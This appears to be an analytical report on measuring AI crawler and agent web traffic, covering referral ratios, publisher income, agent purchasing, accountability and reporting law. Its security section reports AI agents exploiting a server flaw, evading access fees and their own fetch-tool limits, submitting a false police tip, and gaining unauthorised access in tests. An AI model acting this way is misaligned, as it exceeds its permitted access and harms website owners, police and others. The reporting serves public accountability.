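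The number of requests a site receives is a poor measure of what they cost to serve. PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio* reports that PatronView, a database for researching charitable donors, blocked Amazon's crawler after recording about 117,000 requests a day, or only 1.4 a second. A cache could answer them cheaply if they were for popular pages, but a small company might struggle if each one started a new database search. Some of the cost is avoidable. According to Cloudflare, more than half of crawl traffic from bots it considers legitimate goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

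### Publishers' income

A publisher's loss is the number of human visits that AI answers have replaced, multiplied by the income per visit. Suppose a site would have had 100,000 human visits in a month without AI answers but had 88,000. At $20 per thousand visits, it lost $240. Nobody can observe the 100,000, so an analyst has to estimate it from earlier months or from similar sites that AI answers affect less.

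Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of website, though some of those readers may have left for reasons unrelated to AI. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* found that Google sent news sites about 9% fewer visitors in March 2025 than in January. Weiss and colleagues attribute about 88% of referral traffic to Google, so a drop of that size would reduce a typical site's referrals by around 8%. All the AI assistants and other search engines share the remaining 12%, so Google's behaviour matters far more to publishers' income than any AI company's.

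### The crawl-to-refer ratio

The best-known figure in this debate compares the pages a company's bots request with the visitors the company sends back. Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, introduced it for Cloudflare in July 2025:

crawl-to-refer ratio = HTML requests from the operator's bots ÷ HTML requests that name the operator's site in the Referer header

A browser's Referer header names the page whose link the visitor followed, so a website can use it to count the visitors each company sends. If a company's bots request 5,000 pages and its site sends 10 visitors, the ratio of requests to visitors is 500. This ratio combines training crawlers, which cannot send visitors, with fetchers, whose answers can include a link. In one week of June 2025, it ranged from 70,900 for Anthropic to 0.1 for the French company Mistral, which sent ten visitors for every page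 it requested.

The next table gives more recent values, which two companies downloaded from Radar. The third-quarter figures come from TechnologyChecker, and the others come from SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) and its November report.

| Pages requested per referral, 2026 | January | Third quarter | October | November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 111 | 1,083 | 4,049 | 4,512 |
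| OpenAI | – | 309 | 782 | – |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 988 | 484 | 486 |
| Google | – | 4.9 | – | – |
| DuckDuckGo | – | – | 4.0 | – |
| Mistral | – | 310,122 | No referrals | – |

In January, Anthropic requested 430 times as many pages per referral as Perplexity. By November it requested about a ninth as many. SEOmator found that the share of referrals from Anthropic's site claude.ai rose about 100-fold over that period, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in Anthropic's ratio. This supports Anthropic's 2025 statement to Dataconomy that its new web search was sending a rapidly growing number of visitors, though Anthropic also said it couldn't confirm Cloudflare's figures. Perplexity's ratio rose 41-fold while its crawler's share of AI-bot requests grew about ninefold, so Perplexity probably also sent fewer visitors, unless total AI crawling more than quadrupled.

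The ratio counts only referrals that carry a Referer header. Belson and Rhea explain that visits from Claude's app don't carry one, and they believe the same is true of other companies' apps, so the published ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. Suppose a company's bots request 309,000 pages and 1,000 people follow its links. If 600 of those visits lack the header, the ratio comes out at about 770 instead of 309, even though the publishers received all 1,000 visits.

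Extra crawling fits the data better than missing headers as the main reason for the rise in OpenAI's ratio. OpenAI's share of verified-bot requests rose 2.1-fold, from an average of 5.6% in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker, to 11.8% in October, according to SEOmator. The ratio rose 2.5-fold, so extra crawling could explain most of the increase. The missing headers would then account for a drop of about a sixth in recorded referrals. SEOmator believes they are the main reason, because its own website's analytics showed that ChatGPT's links had stopped carrying the header.

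In Search Engine Journal, Forrester lists seven values for Anthropic's ratio, from 70,900 down to 2,237, that various publications attributed to Cloudflare within about 13 months. Two values for the same month differed by a factor of about 17. Some values covered a week and others a month or a quarter, and a crawler's pace can change greatly in that time. The ratio also depends on which websites are measured. One analyst compared Cloudflare's network with a smaller panel over the same period and found that one company's ratio differed by a factor of about two.

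PPC Land describes two more versions. Microsoft's Clarity calculates one from its own tracking, and Cloudflare's *Attribution Business Insights* includes the other. The Cloudflare product gives site owners figures for their own websites and identifies referrals by labels in the link's address instead of the header. Values from different versions aren't comparable.

Even a perfectly measured crawl-to-referral ratio wouldn't show how much income publishers lost. If an AI company halved its crawling, its ratio would halve, but publishers would get the same visitors and income from it. Using the ratio to decide which bots to block can also reduce a publisher's traffic. PatronView blocked Anthropic's search crawler after measuring 35,000 requests per referral in its own logs. But researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic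 within six weeks. They attribute the loss mainly to publishers' names getting less exposure in AI answers, which the ratio doesn't measure. An earlier version of their study put the loss at 23% of monthly visits for large publishers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Advertising spending

An advertiser needs to know how many agent impressions remain after filtering, because it pays for those. In the invented hotel campaign described earlier, 700 agent impressions passed the filters, or 0.9% of the 81,000 in the final count. At $10 per thousand, the hotel chain would spend $7 of its $810 on agents.

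The campaign's invalid rate of 10% would mislead the advertiser because it leaves out those 700 impressions. Reporting agents on a separate line, as suggested earlier, would give the right number if verification companies also checked a sample of valid impressions for agents they had missed.

### Delegation of economic activity

HUMAN Security provides the best available evidence of what agents do on websites. In 2025, 77% of the agent traffic it observed was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5.0% on log-in and other authentication pages, 3.6% on content pages and 2.3% on checkout pages.

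Unlike a traffic share, this breakdown shows what agents do on the sites they visit. They mostly looked things up, but about 16% of their activity was on account, authentication and checkout pages, where an agent can change an account or spend money. The figures would be more informative beside the same breakdown for people, which HUMAN Security doesn't give. If people also made 2.3% of their page views at the checkout, agents would be shopping in much the same way as their users.

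HUMAN Security concludes that agents are now completing purchases, but its percentages are shares of page views. By its figures, 2,300 of every 100,000 agent page views would be on checkout pages. Those views would represent 2,300 purchases if each purchase took one checkout page and no attempts failed, but only about 144 if each attempt took four pages and one in four succeeded.

The value of purchases matters as well as their number. HUMAN Security found that 55.8% of traffic from agentic browsers went to e-commerce sites, while 38.4% of traffic from purpose-built agents went to travel sites. One flight can cost as much as dozens of household items, so purpose-built agents could account for a much larger share of spending than of page views.

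The proportion of online purchases that agents complete, by number and by value, best answers the question. Shops record the price of every order and AI companies record their own agents' steps, but combining these records would require a marker on each order. The marker should distinguish agents that chose the product from those that only filled in the payment form, since people delegate much more when they let an agent choose.

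The 7,851% growth in agent traffic is a poor measure of how much purchasing people delegate to agents. It combines purchases with product searches, and an agent that became better at shopping might open fewer pages per purchase, so delegation could grow while agent traffic fell.

### Accountability

If an agent damages a website or breaks its rules, the owner needs to find out who is responsible. The relevant measure is the share of agent sessions that the owner can trace to an operator by a signature or a verified address. Suppose the owner can trace 100 agent sessions and estimates, after correcting for agents the detector missed, that there were 500 in total. The traceable share is 20%. If the detector missed more than the owner thinks and the true total is 1,000, the share is 10%.

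Tracing a session to a company may not show who sent the agent, because it could have been a customer. Usually only the company can link the session to that customer's account. If someone runs an open-source agent on their own computer, there may be no company to ask.

Several published figures have the wrong denominator for measuring what share of agent sessions anyone could trace. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* tracks whether AI companies' bots follow good practices and how widely the top 200,000 websites have adopted standards for agents. These panels describe bots and websites, not sessions. The verified share of all bot traffic doesn't measure traceable agent sessions either, because most of that traffic comes from crawlers.

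### Security and harm

For security, what an agent does matters far more than how many pages it opens. HUMAN Security describes an agent that someone apparently used to test payment cards. In two sessions, the agent tried 11 times to add a card and 6 times to pay, then tried to spend loyalty points instead. On a site with 100,000 sessions, those two would be 0.002% of the total.

A useful rate compares harmful actions with other actions of the same kind. HUMAN Security reports such rates for attacks in general. At its typical customer in 2025, attempts to take over accounts made up less than 3.5% of login traffic, and attempts to test stolen cards made up less than 0.4% of checkout traffic. Publishing the same rates for agents alone would show whether they are more dangerous than other visitors at login or checkout.

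Agents can also cause harm that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching pages

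Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

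Submitting a form takes only a few requests, so this incident wouldn't show up in any traffic statistic. It did little harm, but a more convincing tip might have reached detectives and wasted their time, or raised a family's hopes. The case also matters for accountability, because the police had the submission in their records and still didn't know that an AI had written it.

The report doesn't show how common such actions are. It gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts (records of a model's runs) that Anthropic reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The cases also come from tests and internal use, so they can't show how often customers' agents do similar things.

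Where Anthropic does give numbers, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, but the rate is one in 2.3 million if the denominator includes only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access.

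A test designed to provoke hacking can give a much higher rate. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. The 21% is important evidence of how the model behaves in such a test, but it would be a badly wrong estimate for ordinary browsing.

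Reports should therefore give the number of serious incidents at each severity level beside the number of runs in which the agent could reach the internet. Even a careful count is a minimum, because it can miss incidents, as happened with the fourth case.

### What the law requires

No law in the European Union or the United States appears to require AI companies to report how many websites their agents visit or how many purchases those agents make. The closest requirements concern training data and serious accidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the names of the provider's crawlers and the domains that supplied the most content, but not the visits that agents make for users.

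The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Both laws mainly concern grave events, such as deaths, so they probably don't cover a false tip that ended up as spam. Anthropic presents its October report as part of its own effort to publish more about its models' behaviour.

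Websites have no general duty to report agent traffic either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish their average number of monthly users every six months. Platforms may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking of people, but they don't have to publish how many they left out. Prominent proposals for new AI laws have focused on dangerous capabilities and outside testing, and none appears to include statistics on agent traffic.

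### Mandatory reporting by operators

The argument for mandatory reporting is that operators have records of their agents' steps that websites can't obtain. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have counted the incident themselves. Under voluntary reporting, each company also chooses what to publish, and one that discloses its agents' mistakes may look worse than a competitor that doesn't. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

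A regulator could ask each large operator for monthly totals of tasks, page loads, logins, form submissions, purchases and incidents, along with the total value of the purchases.

**Privacy.** An agent's log can reveal someone's health, finances or political interests. Totals by type of website avoid most of this risk, but a small category in a single month might still contain only a few people. Statistical offices handle the same problem by withholding figures based on too few cases. A rule for agentic browsers should apply only while the agent has control, or it would require companies to record ordinary browsing.

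**Trade secrets.** Monthly totals would show competitors how quickly a product is growing. A regulator could collect each company's figures in confidence and publish only the sum, but this would offer little protection in a concentrated market. Meta and OpenAI made 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security recorded in October, so either could subtract its own figure from the total and roughly estimate the other's. Rounding the totals and delaying their publication would make them less useful to competitors.

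Large operators probably keep most of these records already, for billing and safety checks. A start-up may not, and reports would be hard to collect from people who run open-source agents themselves. A size threshold would exempt both groups, but the published total would then cover only large companies' agents. If users moved to exempt agents, the total could fall while agents' real activity grew.

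A company could game its reported totals by counting one shopping trip as a single task or as 20, or by calling its agent a fetcher to keep it out of the count. Logins and completed purchases are harder to redefine than tasks. The audits and seeded visits described earlier would expose some false totals.

The case for mandatory reporting seems strongest for incidents and for actions that change something. These events affect other people, and the websites involved often can't recognise them. Page loads are less urgent, and better sampling and detection can partly measure them without new legal duties.

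### A minimum disclosure list

In his article on the crawl-to-refer ratio, Forrester suggests asking what period a figure covers, what its publisher grouped together, and where the collection stopped. A share of web traffic needs a few more details. The next table lists them and applies them to Cloudflare's June 2026 figure of 57.5%.

| What to publish with a share | Cloudflare's 57.5% |
| --- | --- |
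| The class counted | All automated clients, whether or not they use AI |
| The total | Requests from people and bots together |
| The unit | HTML requests |
| The exact period | Early June 2026, but news reports rarely gave the start and end |
| The websites covered | Sites on Cloudflare's network, which handles more than 20% of the web |
| The classification rule and its version | A score below 30 means "likely automated"; the full method is not public |
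| Traffic left undecided | None reported, as the chart has only two classes |
| Error rates | Not published |
| Absolute counts | Not published with the share |
| Later revisions | No complete public record |
| What the publisher sells | Bot management and paid crawling |

Anyone who looks can find most of the first five details. The missing error rates are a more serious problem, because without them nobody can tell how far the true share might be from 57.5%. A careful version of the claim would be, "In early June 2026, Cloudflare classed 57.5% of HTML requests on its network as automated, including bots that have nothing to do with AI. It has not published an error rate."

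Cloudflare's own summaries can be less complete. *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026) introduces its subject by claiming that more than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. The figure for automated traffic needs a unit, since bots made only 36.2% of all requests that month. To support the claim about growth, the summary would have to define "agent" and give the starting and current shares.
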